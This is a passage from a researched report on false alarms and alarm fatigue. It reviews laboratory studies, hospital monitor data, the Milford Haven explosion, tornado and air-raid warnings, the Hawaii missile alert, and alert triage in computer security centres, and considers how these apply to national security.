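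In a later experiment, the cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, students checked most of them, and no student ignored more than 90%. Students in that group made the right decision on 98% of alarms, compared with 82% in the group where 30% of alarms were false, because students who trusted their alarms were more likely to act without checking. But the checks reduced the number of arithmetic tasks students completed, to an average of about 61 across the three groups with the highest share of false alarms, from about 75 in the first experiment.

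A third experiment, with 60 students, made each check take about 14 seconds, but this changed little. The fourth, with 60 more students, added another job, replacing coolant in the plant's tanks. Students in the 10% group left most alarms unanswered, and three of the 12 ignored more than 90%. In the 30% group, checking was still the most common response. The cry-wolf effect returned only when very low precision was combined with a heavy workload.

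An experiment with computer security alerts suggests the same. In *Cry Wolf* (Roden and Layman, 2020), 51 participants each reviewed 50 "impossible travel" alerts on a website. These alerts appear when the same account is used in two cities, such as Seattle and Moscow, in less time than it takes to travel between them. An intruder may have the password, or the user may be connecting through a private network that hides their location. Participants used a written guide to decide whether to escalate each alert. Half the alerts were false for 25 participants, and 86% were false for the other 26.

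*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) compared two groups with different false alarm rates. The groups did not differ significantly in the share of real attacks they caught. The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision, the share of its escalated alerts that were real, was 47% lower.

The lower base rate alone could explain the fall in precision, even if analysts' judgment was no worse. An analyst who escalated 75% of real alerts and 25% of false ones would have a precision of 75% in the first group and only 33% in the second. In both groups, participants classified about three-quarters of the alerts correctly. In his thesis on the experiment, *An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (2019), Roden suggested that false alarms may even help analysts by teaching them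 what normal activity looks like.

Half of the participants finished within 16 minutes, and nobody had a deadline. The experiment shows that people can handle a short run of mostly false alerts when they have the information and time to check each one, but it can't show how well they would do in the seventh hour of a shift.

### Compliance and reliance

An alarm system also influences people when it is silent. A guard with a good fence sensor can do paperwork until it sounds. Joachim Meyer, in *Conceptual Issues in the Study of Dynamic Hazard Warnings* (2004), distinguished **compliance**, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from **reliance**, which is staying relaxed when it doesn't. In principle, false alarms should reduce compliance because they make the alarm less believable, while misses should reduce reliance because they make silence less reassuring.

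Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read, and pressed a key when the gauge left its safe range. Eight students had no help. The rest had one of three versions of an automated voice warning. The first was perfect. The second caught all 40 times the gauge left its safe range but added 32 false alarms. The third raised no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40.

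The misses had the effect that Meyer's theory predicts. Students with the miss-prone voice kept checking the gauge when the voice was silent, and they steered worse as a result. But they trusted the voice when it spoke, and responded to true alarms in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect voice.

False alarms harmed both the response to alarms and performance on the main task. Students who had heard many of them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm. They also steered badly before any alarm had sounded, which suggests that they were watching the gauge instead of their main task. They had no rational reason to watch it, because this voice never missed a failure and the experimenters had told them which kind of error to expect. Wickens, Dixon and colleagues had used eye tracking in a simulated drone flight and seen a similar shift of attention towards the raw readings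 when false alarms were common (*Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*).

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are more noticeable than misses, so people may conclude that the whole system is bad. That is plausible, but other experiments have produced conflicting results. Manzey and colleagues found no sign that false alarms reduced reliance, although they had not designed their experiments to detect it. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007), Wickens and Colcombe found that student pilots complied less as false alerts increased but did better at their other task, perhaps because they had stopped giving the alerts much attention. The evidence that false alarms weaken compliance is much stronger than the evidence that they weaken reliance.

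### When an aid is worse than no aid

The students with the false-alarm-prone voice detected failures less well than the students without one. Wickens and Dixon, in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007), tried to find the reliability below which an aid makes performance worse. They collected 35 comparisons from 16 studies of people working with and without an imperfect aid, and scored each by whether the aid had significantly helped, significantly hurt or made no clear difference. A line fitted to the scores crossed zero, where help and harm balance, at a reliability of 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%. They concluded that an aid below that level is likely to do more harm than good.

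Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) repeated the exercise with stricter rules for the US Federal Aviation Administration in *Separation Management*. They dropped studies without a proper comparison group, added newer studies, and measured the size of each effect. Their crossing point was 65%, with a confidence interval of 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies had found that an aid made things worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar tasks. Without those two, the line would have had no crossing point.

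The 70% figure is easy to misuse because "reliability" here means accuracy. The detector in the previous section's worked example would pass easily, although nearly all its alarms were false. Rein and colleagues looked for a similar cutoff for precision but found no statistically reliable relationship between precision and the benefit of an aid.

The comparison also assumes that people could do the job unaided. That is true of a student watching one gauge, but nobody can read 10 million network events a day. For most national security alarms, the relevant alternative to a poor detector is a better detector or a different use of the same staff.

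### Why responses weaken

Researchers have offered at least five explanations for a slow or missing response, and they make different predictions.

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Learned distrust | People respond less after experiencing false alarms, and the distrust may spread to other alarms |
| Rational response to low precision | People respond according to the odds and the costs, and change when either changes |
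| Overload | People respond less when they have more work, even if the alarms are good |
| Falling vigilance | People respond less the longer they have been on watch |
| Low-prevalence effect | People check the alarm but overlook the threat, because they so rarely find one |

Manzey and colleagues' experiments help to separate the first four explanations. The monitor was equally good at telling faulty containers from sound ones in every group, but students responded very differently depending on the odds that an alarm was correct. That fits both distrust and rational calculation. But if students had simply distrusted the alarms, they would have kept ignoring bad ones when a check became available, and instead they checked them. Overload also mattered, since students given an extra task went back to ignoring alarms, though mainly those whose alarms were most often false.

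Calculation can't fully explain these responses either. Students in the second experiment checked most alarms when 90% were false, but often acted without checking when 90% were true. The chance of a mistake from not checking and the penalty for it were the same in both cases. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people would rather be wrong by following an alarm than by ignoring one.

There is some evidence that distrust of one automated aid spreads to others. Keller and Rice, in *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, gave 36 participants two gauges, each with an automated aid that had its own level of reliability, and found that they did not judge the two aids separately. If analysts do the same, a detector that often gives false alarms could weaken their response to a reliable one on the same screen.

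Falling vigilance does not explain these results well. In Manzey's first experiment, students with precise alarms still answered nearly all of them in the second half, and in the second experiment students ignored fewer alarms over time. Tiredness alone would have made everyone respond less. However, each half lasted only about 13 minutes, so falling vigilance could still matter on a long night shift.

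The fifth explanation, the **low-prevalence effect**, comes from research on visual search. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked people to look for tools in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Those who rarely found a tool gave up sooner and answered "no" more readily, even though the tools were no harder to see.

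This effect is especially worrying because checking doesn't protect against it. An officer may look at the image for every alarm and still pass the one that shows a weapon. Manzey's students could not make this mistake because their check always gave the right answer. Layman and Roden's participants could make it, but 14% of the alerts in their harder group were real, and with only seven real alerts per person, a small effect would be difficult to detect.

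Sandia National Laboratories' *Characterizing Human Performance* describes the same problem among security analysts, who become biased towards answering "no threat" when most alarms are false. It adds that if alarms occurred only for actual attacks, an analyst might never see an alarm. Fewer false alarms would relieve distrust and overload, but the low-prevalence effect depends on how often people find a real threat among the things they examine. Removing harmless alarms helps because a larger share of the remaining ones are real, but analysts still get very little practice at finding threats if there are almost none to find.

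### Why air traffic controllers kept responding

The best-known evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic controllers at work. American air traffic control software raises a "conflict alert" when two aircraft seem likely to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. The tracks showed whether each alert was true, whether and how soon an aircraft then changed course, and whether the aircraft came closer than the rules allow.

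Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true alerts, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. This suggests that false alerts did not weaken the controllers' responses.

One reason is that the controllers were already watching the aircraft. They often acted before the alert sounded, so it mostly confirmed what they knew. Like Manzey's students with the check menu, they could check an alert themselves, but looking at the radar was their main job and took no time away from it. An analyst who reads an alert about an unfamiliar laptop doesn't already know what the laptop has been doing.

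The alerts were also fairly precise, with about 53% of them true, well above the level at which Getty and colleagues saw responses slow down. Controllers probably also forgave the false alerts easily, since they could see two aircraft converging and understand why the software reacted. With only five facilities, a modest cry-wolf effect could have gone undetected.

Wickens and colleagues would have got a very different impression by counting unanswered alerts. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (2007), a government report, found that controllers made no response to most of the alerts it examined, but many of those alerts were very brief. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used the length of alerts and controllers' responses to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts at en route centres were nuisances.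 That estimate can't be used to test for a cry-wolf effect, because it treats a missing response as a sign that the alert didn't need one. Wickens and colleagues avoided this problem by judging the alerts from the aircraft's paths.

Some controllers work with alarms that are false far more often. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in West African upper airspace, and experts judged 313 of them false. We can learn little from the American result about how people respond when nearly every alarm is false, and security alarms are often closer to the West African ones in accuracy.

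### Automation bias

People can also trust a machine too much and accept its output without the checking that the situation calls for. This **automation bias** can lead them to act on a false alarm, or to overlook a threat because no alarm sounded.

Skitka asked in *Automation*, a report for NASA, whether people are less vigilant when they have automated help. In an experiment she published with two colleagues in 1999, students flew a simulated aircraft with accurate gauges, and some also had an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to flag a problem, the students who had it missed the problem 41% of the time, compared with 3% for students without an aid. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

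The aid's good record probably explains much of the difference from the cry-wolf experiments. About 94% of its prompts were correct, so the students had little reason to question the next one. Workload also matters, because busy people save time by skipping the check. Whether they then ignore the alarm (the cry-wolf effect) or obey it (automation bias) depends on how often it has been right. In Manzey's fourth experiment, students with an extra task ignored most alarms when 10% were correct and obeyed most when 70% were correct.

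Both errors could therefore occur in the same organisation. A junior analyst sees hundreds of raw alerts, most of them false, and learns to dismiss them. A senior official sees only the few that passed several rounds of checking, and may learn that such warnings are usually sound. The official would then be more likely to accept a false one, particularly when busy with other work during a crisis.

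But people don't always trust a good aid. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, participants had a very capable aid (d′ = 3) that showed the certainty of each judgment. They still used its advice poorly, and much less efficiently than pairs of people working together combined their judgments.

There is little direct evidence yet on how analysts respond to alerts from modern AI. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* proposes an experiment with 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners to test whether better displays of an AI's confidence improve triage, but reports only simulations. The closest recent experiments come from railways and hospitals.

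*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) asked people to rate a simulated AI that highlighted people near railway tracks. One experiment, with 33 participants, compared misses with false alarms, such as a highlighted safety vest with nobody in it. Across the experiments, ratings depended most on how close the people in the pictures were to the tracks, although participants were told that the AI could not take this into account. So people may lose trust in a detector because of one mistake that looks dangerous, whatever its overall error rate.

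*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested whether hiding AI advice that is likely to be wrong limits automation bias. In the experiment, 259 clinicians chose diagnoses and treatments for written cases of acute respiratory failure. They were right 66% of the time without AI. This fell to 56% when they saw inaccurate AI advice, and recovered to 64% when the software withheld that advice and told them it had done so.

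However, when the AI withheld its advice, the clinicians missed 18% more diagnoses and 35% more treatments than they did with no AI. They had to answer a question to confirm that they understood what a withheld prediction meant, but many still seem to have taken it as a sign that nothing was wrong. Analysts might make the same mistake if software hides low-confidence alerts.

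## Evidence from hospitals, industrial control rooms and public warnings

In most laboratory experiments on false alarms, students took part in a short session and lost points if they missed a warning. Nurses, refinery operators and people who live in tornado-prone areas deal with alarms for years, and lives can depend on how they respond. Their behaviour is harder to interpret because nobody randomly assigns them to reliable or unreliable alarms.

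### How many hospital alarms matter

A bedside monitor in intensive care tracks a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen. It raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its set range or the software detects a dangerous heart rhythm. Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014), in *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, recorded every alarm from the 77 adult intensive care beds at a San Francisco hospital for 31 days. The monitors produced about 2.56 million alarms for 461 patients. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 per bed per day.

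Four nurse scientists judged 12,671 alarms for six serious heart rhythms and found that 89% were false. When a monitor reported that a heart had stopped, they checked the patient's blood pressure and all seven electrical traces of the heart, and judged the alarm false if the pressure was steady or any trace showed a heartbeat. Some of the false alarms arose because the heartbeat was faint in some traces but clear in others, so the monitor already had the information needed to correct the error.

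Even the true alarms rarely called for treatment. Of 168 alarms that correctly identified ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially fatal heart rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

*Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* (Fernandes, Miles and Lucena, 2020) describes a week-long count of alarms in a children's intensive care unit, published by Lawless in 1994. Of the 2,176 alarms, 68% were false, staff had set off another 26% while handling the patient or equipment, and about 5% led to a change in treatment. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less, so many would have stopped before a nurse reached the cot.

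### What nurses did on video

In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia examined whether frequent alarms slow nurses down. They filmed 36 nurses in patients' rooms for 210 hours in 2012 and 2013, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on an ordinary ward. They recorded whether each alarm described the patient correctly and whether it warranted treatment or a consultation, and avoided the words "true" and "false". In intensive care, 76% of the alarms about patients' conditions were correct but only 13% warranted action. On the ward, 39% were correct and 1% warranted action. Alarms that were correct but required no action correspond to what security analysts call benign triggers.

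Bonafide and colleagues then measured how long the nurse took to enter or look into the room after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician present. They grouped these alarms by the number of alarms needing no action that the same patient had produced in the previous two hours.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
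|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

In intensive care, the typical response took ten times as long after 80 or more useless alarms as after fewer than 30. On the ward, the typical response hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. Differences this large would be worrying if fatigue caused them, but the study was too small to rule out other causes. The group with 80 or more useless alarms contained only 27 intensive care alarms and 58 ward alarms. A patient who sets off 80 alarms in two hours also differs from one who sets off ten. The nurse may have just left that patient's bedside and known why the monitor kept sounding, or may have been busy with someone else.

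The same group ran a larger study on a ward in 2014 and 2015, with 100 children, 38 nurses and 551 hours of video, and this time adjusted for many of those differences. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of useless alarms in the previous two hours no longer had any effect on response time. Other things did:

| Circumstance | Typical response | Otherwise |
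|---|---|---|
| The alarm was for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes |
| The nurse had only this patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes (more than two patients) |
| The nurse had less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes |
| An earlier alarm from this patient had needed action | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes |
| No family member was in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes |

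People who cite the first study as proof of alarm fatigue should also cite the second, which is the better study of wards. The second study did not cover intensive care, where the pattern in the first was clearest.

The nurses in the second study seem to have been estimating how likely an alarm was to need urgent action. They responded faster if the alarm was for something lethal or the patient had needed help before, and more slowly if a parent was there to call out. *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), a direct observation study, also found that nurses use clinical details and context to decide how to respond. The estimates made by nurses in the second video study may have been good. Only 50 of its 11,745 alarms needed action, and Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* reports that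 nurses answered those in under a minute on average.

That last figure probably overstates somewhat how well the nurses did. In the first study, an alarm counted as needing action if it led to treatment or a consultation, or should have. If the second study used a similar definition, it would count a problem that a nurse caught early and treated, but might not count the same problem if it had passed before a slower nurse arrived. Fifty alarms is also a small sample for judging how often nurses miss something serious.

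The second study also doesn't rule out fatigue that builds up slowly. Its two-hour count of recent alarms can't measure the effect of several years of alarms, and nurses with more than a year's experience took twice as long to respond as new nurses. The experienced nurses might have learned to ignore alarms in general, or just which ones to ignore. Response times also rose slightly with each hour of a shift, which is consistent with falling vigilance, an effect the short laboratory sessions could hardly test.

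More recent evidence from emergency departments again suggests that staff keep responding quickly to the alarms they consider most serious. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) covers 396,011 alarms from three Swedish hospitals over two months. About 340,000 were technical alarms, caused by problems such as a loose electrode. Staff confirmed the most severe alarms in a median of 11 seconds and the less severe clinical ones in 132 seconds. The researchers estimate that an extra 100 alarms an hour would add less than a second to the first figure and about 21 seconds to the second. However, staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor, which they can do quickly without thinking about the patient. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were false.

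### Self-reports and deaths

Most research on alarm fatigue in hospitals asks people about it rather than observing their behaviour. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and listed 27 uses of a method for measuring alarm fatigue. Sixteen were questionnaires, six were observations or direct measurements such as response times, four were laboratory tasks from the same two studies, and one was a set of interviews. The reviewers did not assess the quality of the studies.

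Questionnaires can show that nurses find alarms exhausting, which is reason enough to want fewer of them. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026), a review of 13 articles, cites one survey in which 75% of nurses said that alarms increased their physical exhaustion and another in which 93% said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. But people are poor at judging their own reaction times, and the name of the Nurses' Alarm Fatigue Questionnaire reveals the suspected cause, which could influence their answers. The results also conflict. In the studies that Michels and colleagues reviewed, long experience and night shifts were each associated with more fatigue in some hospitals and less in others.

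Video would be useful alongside the forms because what nurses report may not match what they do. In *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, many nurses in a newborn intensive care unit reported that they answered faster when parents were in the room, but the Philadelphia cameras recorded nurses taking nearly twice as long when family was present. The two hospitals may differ, or nurses may remember the embarrassment of an alarm sounding in front of a parent better than how long they took to respond.

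Patients have died after staff missed alarms. Drew and colleagues describe a death in 2010 at a well-known American hospital, where a monitor gave several alarms for a low heart rate before the patient's heart stopped. Nobody working on the unit remembered hearing them, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed.

The number of such deaths is much harder to establish. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (Shah and Senapati, 2026) gives two American counts. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, recorded 98 serious alarm-related events from 2009 to 2012, of which 80 were fatal. The Food and Drug Administration counted 566 alarm-related deaths from 2005 to 2010. "Alarm-related" covers much more than fatigue. Shah and Senapati also cite an analysis of incidents with heart monitors in which errors such as flat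 batteries, badly connected leads and poor communication accounted for about 47% of the reports. Two deaths that Bråberg and colleagues describe happened because staff had switched off the alarms or the monitor. They may have done so because the alarms were a nuisance, or may have forgotten to switch them back on.

### The Milford Haven explosion

Control rooms in refineries and power stations have a different problem. Most alarms there may be accurate, but they arrive too fast to read. The standard example is the explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994.

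Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), investigated the accident and published its findings in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*. One Sunday morning, an electrical storm disturbed several parts of the plant, and a lightning strike started a fire. Operators shut down most of the units but tried to keep the catalytic cracker running, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products. A valve at the outlet of one of its vessels had stuck shut, but the control system showed it as open. Pumps kept filling the vessel with flammable liquid, which escaped through the pressure relief system into the flare line. That line carries waste gas to be burned off and was not built to hold so much liquid. About five hours after the trouble began, a pipe failed and released some 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons, which ignited about 110 metres away.

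In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, the control system gave the two operators 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds, according to HSE's full investigation report of 1997. The operators had no realistic chance of picking out the warnings that mattered. The screens made this harder because none gave an overview of the process. An overview might have shown that liquid was entering the vessel but not leaving it.

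HSE lists the number of alarms as one of several failures. The valve was also badly maintained, the company had modified the plant without assessing the consequences, and the unit should have been shut down hours earlier. With fewer alarms, the operators might have realised that the unit needed to be shut down, but the alarms did not cause the explosion.

Milford Haven is also weak evidence for a cry-wolf effect, because the operators could have missed a warning among 274 others even without a history of false alarms. Many alarms in such a flood accurately report the same disturbance, since one fault upsets the pressure, temperature and flow in the equipment around it. A detector with no false positives could therefore still overwhelm its users.

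### Limits on the rate of alarms

Such floods happen partly because alarms became easier to add. In older control rooms, each alarm needed its own wiring and a place on a crowded panel, so engineers sometimes had to remove an old one to add a new one. From the 1980s, digital control systems let them add an alarm by typing in a value, and some installers put alarms at 20% and 80% of the range of every measurement out of habit.

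After Milford Haven, the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), a British industry body, published a guide to alarm systems known as EEMUA 191. It judges the average number of alarms that one operator receives when the plant is running normally:

| Average rate per operator | EEMUA's judgment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be too demanding |
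| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

The guide considers fewer than ten alarms manageable in the first ten minutes after a major upset. If there are more than 100, it expects operators to abandon the alarm system. IEC 62682, the international standard for alarms in the process industries, treats an average of about six alarms an hour as acceptable and about 12 as the most an operator can manage. It defines ten or more alarms in ten minutes as a flood, and a plant should spend less than 1% of its time in one. The Milford Haven operators would each have had about 125 alarms in ten minutes if they had divided them evenly.

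The limits are based on how long an operator needs to notice an alarm, work out its cause, decide what to do, do it, and check that it worked, all while running the plant. If this takes five minutes and alarms come every two minutes, a backlog builds up even when every alarm is worth answering. The figures are rules of thumb from experience in plants, and simple alarms take less time than complicated ones, so twelve alarms an hour is only an approximate limit.

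By this standard, many hospitals are overloaded. A nurse covering two of the intensive care beds that Drew and colleagues monitored would hear about 16 alarms an hour. The Swedish emergency departments averaged 17 or 18 alarms per nurse per hour in the two busier hospitals and ten in the rural one.

Both documents also define an alarm as something that requires a timely response from the operator. If the operator has nothing to do, engineers should remove the alarm or turn it into a message that nobody has to acknowledge. A refinery can apply this rule because its engineers know in advance what a high level in a tank means and what the operator should do about it. A security analyst usually has to investigate an alert to find out whether it needs a response. The limits on volume carry over to security centres fairly well, but this rule for choosing alarms is much harder to apply there.

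### Tornado warnings

About three in four American tornado warnings are false, meaning that no tornado follows in the area warned. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Simmons and Sutter tested whether false warnings lead to more casualties. They compared casualties from tornadoes that struck the United States from 1986 to 2004 in places where a larger or smaller share of recent warnings had been false, controlling for other factors such as tornado strength.

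Simmons and Sutter found that tornadoes killed and injured more people where false alarms had been more common. An increase of one standard deviation in the false alarm share raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. They also found that the harm from false alarms roughly offset the benefit of longer notice, so forecasters could not save lives simply by warning more readily. Their study is one of the few attempts to estimate how false alarms affect the response to true ones, an effect the standard threshold formula leaves out.

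However, Simmons and Sutter inferred from the casualties that people ignored warnings; they did not observe it. Places with many false alarms may also differ from other places in ways their model did not account for.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues later asked people directly. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015) reports that residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports the earlier result. But residents' beliefs about how often warnings were false were unrelated to the actual rate. It isn't clear how people could react to a rate they don't know, although a habit of ignoring warnings might spread through a community without anyone keeping count.

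*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern states. Neither the actual share of false alarms in a county nor the number of warnings predicted whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to say they took shelter. These are again self-reports, and people may overstate how careful they are, but the surveys are a good reason not to treat the 12–29% figure as settled.

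People may also forgive tornado warnings more easily than other alarms. If residents see the sky turn black and a tornado hits the next town, the warning was false for their own town, but few of them would call it a mistake. American air traffic controllers probably tolerated false conflict alerts for much the same reason.

### Air-raid alerts in Ukraine

After Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, Ukrainians received air-raid alerts through sirens and phones, often several in a day. In *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine*, Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak (2023) used mobile phone location data to measure how much people moved just after an alert. People moved a lot early in the war and less as the months passed. The researchers estimated that 8–15% of civilian casualties later in the period studied would not have happened if people had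 kept responding as they did at first.

This is some of the best evidence of alert fatigue outside a laboratory, because it records what large numbers of people did when their lives were at risk. Phone movement is still an indirect measure, since someone who steps into a windowless corridor takes a sensible precaution but hardly moves the phone. The casualty estimate is less certain than the decline in movement because it also depends on a model of how much danger people avoid by moving.

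It is also unclear how much of the decline comes from false alarms. An alert usually covered a whole region, so it could be correct even if most of the people it woke heard no explosion. Each night without a strike nearby gave them another reason to stay in bed. Each time they sheltered also added to the sleep and working hours they had lost. The decline could therefore be a cry-wolf effect, exhaustion, or a decision to accept some risk in a long war, and phone movements alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

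### The Hawaii missile alert

At 8:07 on the morning of 13 January 2018, phones across Hawaii displayed a false warning that a ballistic missile was on its way and that this was not a drill. An officer at the state's emergency management agency had mistaken an unannounced exercise for a real attack, according to the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American emergency alerts. The recording that started the exercise included both the word "exercise" and the sentence "This is not a drill." The software asked the officer to confirm the alert but did not require a second person to agree.

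A human error caused the false alert, and an automated system passed it on. Within about three minutes, officials had confirmed with the US military's Pacific Command that there was no launch. At 8:13 the agency cancelled the alert, which stopped it from reaching more phones but did not notify people who had already read it. The agency posted a correction on social media at 8:20 but did not send one to phones until 8:45, 38 minutes after the alert and about 18 minutes after a missile from North Korea would have landed. This was partly because the agency had no message prepared for a false alarm and staff first consulted federal officials about how to send one.

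One false alert shows that an agency may be able to warn more than a million people in seconds but have no equally fast way to withdraw the warning. It can't show whether people tire of false alerts. If a false alarm can trigger other decisions, the time until a correction reaches the same people matters as much as the time it takes to discover the error.

### How far this evidence applies to national security

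National security alarms differ among themselves at least as much as they differ from hospital alarms.

| Setting | How often alarms come | When people learn whether the alarm was real | Who responds | Cost of acting on a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital monitors | Many an hour | Usually within minutes | Trained nurses | A short interruption |
| Refinery control rooms | A few an hour, or hundreds in an upset | Minutes to hours | Trained operators | A small adjustment, or a costly shutdown |
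| Tornado warnings | A few a year in most places | Within hours | The public | Some time in a shelter |
| Ukrainian air-raid alerts | Up to several a day | Within hours | The public | Lost sleep and work |
| Computer security centres | Often hundreds a day | Sometimes never | Trained analysts | Staff time, or an interrupted service |
| Radiation checks at ports | Frequent, mostly from harmless cargo | After an inspection, or never | Trained officers | A delayed lorry |
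| Missile warning | Rarely, at the level of national leaders | Within about half an hour | Trained crews, then leaders | Possibly a nuclear war |

Security centres and port checks are the most like hospitals, since trained staff answer a steady stream of mostly harmless alarms. The hospital evidence suggests that staff learn which alarms to hurry for rather than ignoring all alarms equally, and the greater danger may be a serious event that looks like a minor one.

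But nurses learn this from feedback that security staff often lack. A nurse who walks into the room can usually see whether the child is blue, and if the nurse misjudges the alarm, the patient's condition will soon show it. An analyst who wrongly closes an alert may not find out for months, if ever. Real cases are also rarer in security. In the larger Philadelphia study, about one alarm in 235 needed action. At the security centre that Ndichu and colleagues cite, about one alert in 10,000 came from a real attack, so an analyst who handled 100 alerts a day would see a real one every 100 working days on average. The low error rates of experienced nurses are therefore a poor guide to how well experienced analysts judge alerts.

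Very rare alarms are more like tornado warnings, for which the evidence is mixed. BioWatch had 149 false positives nationwide between 2003 and 2014, far too few to cause fatigue through volume alone. If officials came to doubt it, it would have been because none of the alarms had been real. That doubt would be a cry-wolf effect or a reasonable conclusion about the detector, depending on how good the detector is.

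The best response to an alarm depends on the consequences of acting on it. A nurse can look in on a patient in a minute, so there is little reason to delay. A leader who retaliates against a missile that doesn't exist could kill millions of people. Some reluctance to believe a missile alarm is therefore desirable, but researchers who measured only response speed would mistake that reluctance for fatigue.

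Finally, hospital monitors and tornado warnings have no opponent, whereas a hostile state can deliberately set off alarms to tire people out, or wait until they have stopped responding. Ukraine is the only setting here where this is a real possibility. Its air force has often put the whole country under alert when a Russian MiG-31K took off, because that aircraft can carry a missile that arrives within minutes. Russia can therefore send millions of people to shelter by flying a single aircraft, or teach them to ignore the alerts by doing so repeatedly.

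## How alerts are sorted and suppressed in computer security centres

Some organisations run a security operations centre for their own network, and others pay an outside firm that monitors several customers.

### From the tool to the analyst

Alerts come from many tools, including network sensors that look for traffic matching known attacks, antivirus programs that report suspicious files on individual computers, and the logs kept by servers and firewalls. A central security information and event management (SIEM) program collects these and applies further rules that combine events. For example, fifty failed logins followed by a success and a large download may be worth investigating, even though one failed login means little. Analysts told Alahmadi and colleagues that they trusted combined alerts more than those from any single tool, partly because they had written the combining rules themselves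 to suit the network.

Ndichu and colleagues describe how analysts usually divide the work. First-tier analysts sort incoming alerts, second-tier analysts investigate the ones that look serious, and third-tier analysts search for hidden intruders and reconstruct past attacks. A first-tier analyst typically takes an alert from the queue, reads the logs around it, follows a "playbook" (a written procedure for that kind of alert), and then closes or escalates the alert. If an outside firm does the monitoring, it may pass the alert to the customer, who decides what to do.

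Analysts often struggle to find out whether somebody had a good reason for the activity, because the alert rarely shows it. One analyst told Alahmadi and colleagues that the team had misread a lack of network traffic on a Friday, because the customer kept a different working week. Another team investigated a surge of strange traffic and eventually learned that someone had installed a new security tool without telling them.

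Analysts may judge alerts well without being able to explain their decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one centre real alarms from that centre. The employees decided correctly in 83% of cases but rarely gave a correct justification. The sample was small, but the gap matters for escalation because the next person may have only the written reason to go on. It also matters for suppression, since an analyst who misunderstands why an alert is harmless may suppress too many alerts.

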